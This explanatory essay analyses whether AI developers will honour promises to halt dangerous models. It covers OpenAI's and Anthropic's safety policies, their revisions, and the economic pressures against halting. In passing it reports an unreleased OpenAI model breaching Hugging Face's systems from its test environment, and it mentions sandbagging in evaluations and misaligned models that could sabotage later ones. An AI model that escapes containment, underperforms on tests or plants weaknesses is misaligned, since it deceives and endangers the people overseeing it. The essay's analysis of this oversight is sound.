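# Will AI developers halt a valuable model when it crosses a preset danger threshold?

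## What have AI developers promised to do when a model becomes dangerous?

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models names abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to a response if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies and lists three dangers as the most common: help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

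The core of a policy is an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and some policies require a halt if the developer does not. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can cause, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what they would do if a given test came out a given way. They also let the developer decide what to do before it has a finished and valuable model.

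### The Seoul pledge, and who has a policy

In May 2024 this company practice became an international pledge. At a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists nine American organisations: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

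The companies that signed the pledge promised that "in the extreme", as the UK government put it, they will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot sufficiently mitigate its risks. Each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as sufficient. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that each must publish a framework explaining which severe risks it would consider intolerable. A company that publishes no thresholds therefore has no defined point at which it must halt.

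Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia) signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

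Having a policy is also not the same as having promised to halt. METR's comparison separates conditions for halting deployment, which means putting a model into use, from conditions for halting development. In December 2025 the twelve developers divided as follows:

| Conditions for halting in the policy | Developers |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
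| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

The top row is already out of date. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, as the governance researchers Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

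Company heads have also made promises that aren't tied to a threshold. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, endorsed slower AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, doubted that they had agreed on what "slow" meant. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Such statements are some evidence of what these people intend, but it would be very hard to catch anyone breaking them because they don't specify a model ability or a test for it.

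### One threshold up close

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of ability has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

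In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it fits either of these descriptions:

- With the help of tools, it can find flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working zero-day exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.)
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

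OpenAI must not release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI can end this halt itself, because it writes the standard and judges whether its safeguards are good enough for development to continue. When it published this version of the policy in April 2025, it had no Critical model and expected to revise the policy before it had one. In September 2026, it designated its model Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*.

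### Four steps that can each fail

A promise like this can stop a model only if someone measures the ability, judges that it meets the threshold, decides on the response, and makes sure it happens.

Developers begin with evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs automated ones first and decides in advance what score indicates that the model may have crossed the threshold. It can then order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour or studies in a biology laboratory. Because a test can miss an ability the model has, OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. The company still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the real world. It also lists "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions,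 as a subject it still needs to research. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step (Anthropic 2026, log of policy changes).

At OpenAI, an internal committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, weighing test scores together with everything else it knows. It can conclude that the model has crossed, that it has not, or that more research is needed. The definition leaves the group plenty of room for judgment because it does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its first verdict on Astra, which was that it could not rule out Critical ability.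 Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Stricter required responses can also make a developer more reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's argument that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would require very costly safeguards or even a pause.

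OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk or act without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Critical is therefore a discretionary trigger, since a person decides whether and how to act after a model crosses the threshold, whereas an automatic trigger would require a halt based on the measurement alone.

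OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership, and any employee can report a suspected violation of its policy, but the policy gives nobody outside the company a comparable power. Leadership also has the final say on changes to the policy, subject to the same board review, so the company can amend a rule it finds too burdensome instead of breaking it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and comply with it, but each developer still sets its own thresholds.

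A promise that depends on four steps is less likely to hold than one that depends on a single step. If each step worked 90% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, the promise would hold 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of the time. But the steps probably aren't independent, because one company carries out all four. A company that badly wants to continue has four chances to be lenient, while one that is determined to stop might well complete every step. The steps would therefore tend to succeed or fail together, depending heavily on what the company wants at the time.

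### Stopping training, internal use or release

"Halt" can mean that a developer stops training a model, stops using it inside the company, or stops releasing it to customers. These steps differ in cost, and outsiders are much more likely to notice some than others.

Holding back a release reduces the developer's sales and gives its rivals time to win customers, but the developer still gets some value from the model because staff can go on using it to write code and run experiments. Outsiders can detect this kind of halt more easily than any other. They will notice if a company withdraws a product or misses an announced date, but not if it delays a model they have never heard of.

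Stopping internal use slows the company's own research, but it can prevent damage that a model might do before any customer uses it, such as breaking out of a test environment or attacking the company's systems. METR's comparison has no separate entry for this kind of halt. OpenAI's policy partly addresses the risk by requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused many internal workloads until it could move them to more secure environments. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

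Stopping training leaves expensive chips idle, or at least moves them to less valuable work, and delays later models that would have built on this one. Outsiders also find it very hard to detect. In the same August post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The public knows about both because OpenAI chose to publish them. A training delay at Anthropic similarly became public when Amodei revealed it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

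The length of a halt also matters, because a company that pauses a model for two weeks has not shown that it would abandon one permanently.

OpenAI has since suggested a different default for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would have to justify continuing, whereas under an if-then commitment training continues until somebody finds a reason to stop it. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would make this a rule at the time.

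### Why compare AI developers with banks?

If-then commitments in AI are only a few years old, and there are few cases to learn from. Banking has decades of cases in which somebody had to decide whether to close an institution that still had value but might do great damage if it stayed open. The main difference is that a bank answers to a supervisor, a public agency that examines it and can restrict or close it, whereas an AI developer largely polices itself.

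A bank lends out mostly other people's money. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million from depositors and $8 million from its owners. The $8 million is its capital, and its capital ratio is 8%. Capital absorbs losses first. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the owners have $3 million left and the bank can still repay every depositor. If the losses reach $10 million, the bank has $90 million and owes $92 million, so it is insolvent. Most insolvent companies would soon be unable to borrow. A bank can carry on because deposit insurance, a public guarantee to repay depositors up to a limit if the bank fails, gives insured depositors little reason to withdraw their money. The owners have nothing left to lose, so they have a strong reason to gamble, since they would keep the winnings and the insurance fund would bear much of the loss.

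A supervisor has to close a failing bank, and doing so destroys value immediately. Loans sell for less in a hurry, borrowers lose a lender that knows them, and the insurance fund may have to pay out at once. Closure prevents a larger loss later, but that loss might never have come if the economy had picked up and the bank had recovered. Holding off in that hope is called forbearance, and US supervisors did it so often in the 1980s that Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring them to act at fixed capital ratios. A developer with a dangerous model faces much the same tradeoff. A halt would certainly and immediately idle its chips, reduce its sales and shrink its lead, while the harm prevented is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people.

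If bank supervisors put off closing banks even though they have no share in the profits, an AI developer has at least as much reason to wait, because halting a model means giving up its own revenue. But a developer can test its model whenever it likes and stop it the same day, while a supervisor has to rely on the bank's reports and periodic examinations, and needs legal grounds to act.

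## Why might a company that meant its promise break it?

A company can promise a halt in good faith and later break the promise, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists call this time inconsistency, where the plan that was best for its maker at the start is no longer best when it has to be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic example of a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believe this, nobody builds. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, so the government will do it. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for levees it had wanted to avoid.

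At each date, the government in this story makes the best choice it can, given what has already happened and what will follow. But by the later date, its choice can no longer affect whether people build. Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented a product, the public would gain if anyone could make it, but a government that refused patents for that reason would get fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a binding rule can do better than a series of sensible decisions. The idea helped earn them a Nobel Prize in 2004, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies it to bank regulation as well as monetary policy.

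A developer that promises to halt gains trust early from prospective staff and customers, and from governments deciding whether to regulate. By the time a model reaches the capability threshold, the company has already received much of the benefit of its promise but has yet to bear any of the losses from halting.

### A worked example

Suppose the promise brings a company trust worth 2, in arbitrary units, and there is a 25% chance that one of its models reaches the threshold. Halting would then cost the company 10 in lost sales and lost ground, but spare it 3 of expected harm to itself, such as damage from an accident. On the day it makes the promise, the company expects that promising and keeping its word will be worth

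2 − 0.25 × (10 − 3) = 0.25.

Not promising is worth 0, so the company promises, and means it.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company keeps the 2 it has already gained, whatever it does next. It would lose 4 in reputation and penalties by breaking the promise, and continuing would expose it to the 3 of expected harm. That total loss of 7 is less than the 10 it would lose by halting, so the company continues. It would continue even if halting would spare the rest of society a loss of 30, because the company doesn't bear that loss.

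The company halts only if the cost of breaking the promise, plus the harm it would spare itself, is greater than the cost of halting. Several changes can reverse the choice:

| Situation at the threshold | Cost of halting | Cost of continuing | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It would halt alone | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Continues |
| Its rivals halt too | 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Halts |
| A legal penalty raises the cost of breaking the promise to 8 | 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Halts |
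| The same, but with only a 50% chance of being caught | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Continues |

When rivals halt too, the company still loses sales, but it doesn't lose its customers to them. This raises the value of making the promise to 2 − 0.25 × (6 − 3) = 1.25. The penalty leaves that value at 0.25, because a company that halts never pays it, but it gives outsiders a reason to believe the promise. Without the penalty, a customer who did the same sum would expect the company to continue, and the company might never gain the trust worth 2. A sincere company can therefore gain by asking for a penalty on itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is either impossible or costly.

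If people believe the promise, a company that plans to break it expects 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1, compared with 0.25 for one that plans to keep it. Both kinds of company have a reason to promise, so the promise alone is little evidence of which kind is making it.

The example leaves out the possibility that a company's leaders care about other people. They would halt even if they gave the harm to others (30) only slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give to the company's own losses. Making the company liable for the same fraction of that harm would have the same effect.

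### What a halt would cost in 2026

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 makes it possible to estimate some of these costs. According to Sacra, an investor research site, the company had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rise from about $90 million to $1.3 billion a week. If lost sales grew in proportion, a 2025 promise to stop selling a model for a month would have become roughly fifteen times as expensive to keep.

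If the company halted a new model, it would mostly lose growth rather than existing revenue, since customers could go on using the old models. Lipschultz and Metz (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of over $11.5 billion in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. If a halt had kept revenue at that level for one more quarter, it would have cost the company about $5.4 billion, not counting customers who left for good. Customers do seem to notice when a company's models fall behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) linked this drop to disappointing models at Anthropic and an impressive one at OpenAI, although seasonal demand may also have contributed.

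The company has also promised to buy computing power. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put its commitments at $441 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate of up to $517 billion for agreements made in the eleven months to August. Even the lowest figure is more than five years of sales at October's rate of $80 billion a year. These contracts resemble the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain because halting costs a company more once it has signed them. Investors and suppliers presumably signed because they expected development to continue.

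Anthropic could afford to stop for a while. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand, nearly eight quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The $80.7 billion loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, came from an accounting revaluation as the company's shares rose. A halt of a few months would threaten its market position much more than its survival.

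How much ground a company would lose by halting depends on how quickly new models appear and how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic released three versions of its Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5) in under a year, so a halt of three or four months could set it back about one version. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer halted. The gap between the top American companies looks much smaller, given how much Anthropic's growth slowed in a single quarter. By these standards, a company would lose little ground in a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August, but it could lose its lead in a year-long one.

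A company might find it especially hard to halt at a threshold for automated AI research, one of the dangers that frontier safety policies most often list. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A halt at that threshold would interrupt that work.

### How rivals change the decision

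The worked example treated rivals' behaviour as fixed. In formal models of AI races, each competitor can respond to the others, and the conclusions depend heavily on who is harmed if something goes wrong.

The best-known early model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses once how safe to be, greater safety slows it down, and the fastest wins. Each also has some "enmity", which is how much it minds a rival winning. A competitor values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 minus the enmity, and a disaster at 0. With no enmity, nobody gains by reducing safety, because any safe win is equally good. If enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so a competitor has a strong reason to risk disaster in order to win. The model assumes that only one developer wins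 and that only the winner's safety matters.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many steps, in which a careful team pays for safety and moves more slowly than a careless one. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the payoffs for each round. If the market is worth 6, safety costs 1, and careless teams work twice as fast, two careful teams get 2 each. If one becomes careless, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both are careless, they get 3 each. Before counting the risk of an accident, a team therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. In the 2019 version, that risk falls only on the careless team. This assumption fits an accident that ruins one company's product, but it overstates a company's reason for caution if the real danger is a catastrophe that mostly hurts other people.

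In more recent race models, a catastrophe harms every player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes a race between two identical players, such as the US and China, in which AI becomes safer over time at a rate neither can influence. Because the players are equally careful, the basic model can't show how a careful developer should respond to a careless one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give two profit-seeking firms more freedom. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, where racing has speed 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own ability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, where the risk is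 a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing pays better than holding back together, so the firms can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown from an even start.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

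The first cutoff is the extra profit growth from racing when both firms speed up together. The second is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone, which is larger because its rival keeps advancing. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the risk is equivalent to 0.9, between the two. A small leader that slows down until a rival that keeps racing catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would earn more if both slowed down.

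Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model internally for months before anyone else sees it, the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. This matters for a halt in training because outsiders can barely observe one. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, and they note that firms that counted harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

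In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three companies. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. This research adds to a shared risk of catastrophe, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. When the companies race, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

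A company racing two others accepts another month of delay only if it would reduce cumulative risk by at least 8.3 percentage points (measured as a hazard, so the points can add up to more than 100). The three acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of the racing company's 8.3 points, ignoring the risk to the other two companies for 0.5, and the prize for the remaining 7.5. By the same formula, if a company fell a year behind two evenly matched rivals, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 17%.

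These numbers aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The large role of the prize comes partly from these choices. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the 8.3 falls to 1.7. The direction of the result is more believable than its size: competition can make a company reject a delay that all the companies would prefer to take together.

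### Reasons to keep the promise anyway

Staff may be the strongest source of reputational pressure, because a developer depends on people its rivals would gladly hire. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies supported pacing AI development. Many of them might resign or speak out if their employer ignored its own threshold. But a threat to leave is weaker if every other leading company is racing too. The State of AI, an industry website, describes an employee who joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and later said the work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

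Governments can reward restraint or punish it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. This is fairly good evidence that the company will accept some harm to its business to keep to a limit it has set. But refusing certain uses left it free to keep improving its models and selling them to everyone else, which a halt in training or release might not.

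Investors have less power to prevent a halt than the amount of money involved suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value its shares lower as a result. Mowshowitz adds that the founders will keep control through a special share. Shareholders would therefore struggle to stop them from halting an expensive model, or from continuing with it.

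Liability raises the cost of an accident to a company, but only up to what the company is worth. Anthropic warns in its filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the company might have to bear much of the loss. But a disaster ten times larger than a company's total value costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it. That gives them a reason to gamble, much like the owners of a nearly insolvent bank. Liability should therefore work best against accidents that a company could survive and pay for.

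A dangerous model can also harm its own developer. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models, so a company has a selfish reason to stop using it internally, even without outside scrutiny. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach fit this pattern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the company's biggest single wake-up call in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Companies will probably halt more readily after an incident than after a test result, because harm that has already happened is easier to weigh than harm that a test only predicts.

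### Would a lone halt just help less careful rivals?

Developers can justify continuing without sounding selfish. If a careful company halts while careless ones carry on, they can argue, the careless ones take the lead and the world is no safer. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive gave a version of this argument as a reason for dropping the company's pause pledge, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company which pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier for nothing.

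The argument for continuing depends first on where the danger comes from. Suppose a careful company's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20% chance (both figures are invented). If only the first company to build such a model can cause the catastrophe, perhaps because its AI would then dominate all others, the careful company lowers the risk from 20% to 10% by staying ahead, so it should continue. But if each model could cause a catastrophe independently of the other, continuing gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and halting reduces it to 20%.

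*Racing to the Precipice* assumes the first kind of danger. Gan's model assumes the second, so a lone company that slows to the common rule's pace reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, though this is only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. An AI that breaks out of its test environment and attacks other companies, as OpenAI's did, is closer to the second kind, because a rival's carelessness does not make that system any safer. The argument is more convincing for a danger in which the first developer gains decisive power over everyone else.

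How long the company's lead would last also matters. A leader with a year's advantage can halt for several months, use the time to make the model safer, and still be ahead, but a company level with its rivals has no such time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a follower has to erase the lead first, which takes longer if it relies on picking up the leader's advances than if it does its own research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to improve alignment. If that's right, even a lead of several months is worth using for safety.

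Rivals may also respond to the halt. In Gan's model, when the leader makes a large cut, rivals reduce the share of their computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. After a small cut, whether they slow down or speed up depends on how much the prize is worth compared with the rest of their business. Governments might respond too, because a company's decision to give up billions of dollars over a test result would be unusually strong evidence of danger. A lone halt still might not help, but the prediction that rivals will carry on regardless needs evidence.

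Competition from less careful rivals is a weaker reason to release a model than to keep training it, because a company can still do research with a model it withholds from customers. However, the lost revenue would eventually leave the company with less money for computing power.

Any company can make this argument, whatever its real reasons. Most developers can describe themselves as more careful than some competitor, and outsiders can't easily check how careful that competitor is or how far behind it is. The argument also doesn't depend on what the tests found. If having a competitor is enough to justify continuing, it justifies continuing at every threshold, and the promise to halt meant very little, because the company knew it had rivals when it made the promise.

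A company could make its argument about rivals more credible by stating in advance which of their actions would release it from its promise, and what evidence it would accept. OpenAI's policy does something like this for safeguards. The company could also support a binding rule for everyone, which it should want if rivals are the real obstacle. In the worked example, a common halt raises the value of the promise from 0.25 to 1.25. Amodei has called for such coordination, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will go beyond admitting outside evaluators only if the whole industry does. But supporting a rule demands little of a company while the rule is unlikely to pass. Using its existing lead to halt is a greater sacrifice, and a company that is a year ahead but refuses to halt for even three months needs a reason other than its rivals.

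## Have the written promises survived?

Anthropic has removed its general promise to pause. OpenAI's policy still requires a halt at its highest threshold, but the company has said it is rewriting the document. Both companies have also added clauses about what they may do if a rival is less careful.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. The company placed its models at the time in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever it could build them faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for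 their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Version 1.0 set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would raise the alarm while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. If the alarm came before the next level's security measures were ready, the company would stop training and investigate:

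- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and continue.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had.

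The fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine loosening the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would first consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

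Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more ways to avoid a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave "the same level of assurance". If none were adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Version 2.0 dropped the earlier promise to plan the company's finances for a pause.

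Version 2.0 was stricter in one respect. Anthropic now had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. But the company also dropped its fixed tests and the sixfold buffer, because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support them.

A new footnote also reversed the old one about rivals. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems were overall, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

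Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the main promise and added thresholds, but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, kept the same steps for halting but narrowed the security standard that a model had to meet to avoid them. ASL-3 security previously had to protect the weights against theft by employees, except for highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 also excluded theft by any employee who had persistent access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access.

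Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the model. The argument is reasonable, but the company activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it relaxed part of the standard just as it had to meet that standard.

### What replaced the pause in version 3.0

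Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced the general duty to pause with two lists: what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ a lot for the most dangerous models. If a model could help a well-resourced team create a biological weapon far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that such a team couldn't defeat the model's safeguards or steal its weights. This would probably require security close to SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses of the model and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats.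 Under the earlier versions, this gap between the safeguards a model needs and those it has would have been a reason to halt.

Version 3.0 also added three ways for people to see what the company is doing:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects.
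- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If rivals' behaviour plays a major role in a decision to continue, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.
- **External review** is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that matters. Reviewers see almost everything, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their disagreements. They can't stop a release.

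These additions make it harder to continue quietly with a dangerous model. They don't require the company to stop.

An appendix on competitors contains the only remaining duties to delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
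| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety matches theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one of them is careless | No duty to delay |

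The last row is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows, and it covers the case where a halt would be most expensive. The duties to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. A model could therefore reach the threshold for new biological weapons without triggering either duty.

The meaning of "highly capable" has changed too. Under version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for AI research if it could fully automate the work of one entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Version 2.1 split these into separate thresholds, and version 3.0 kept only the higher one.

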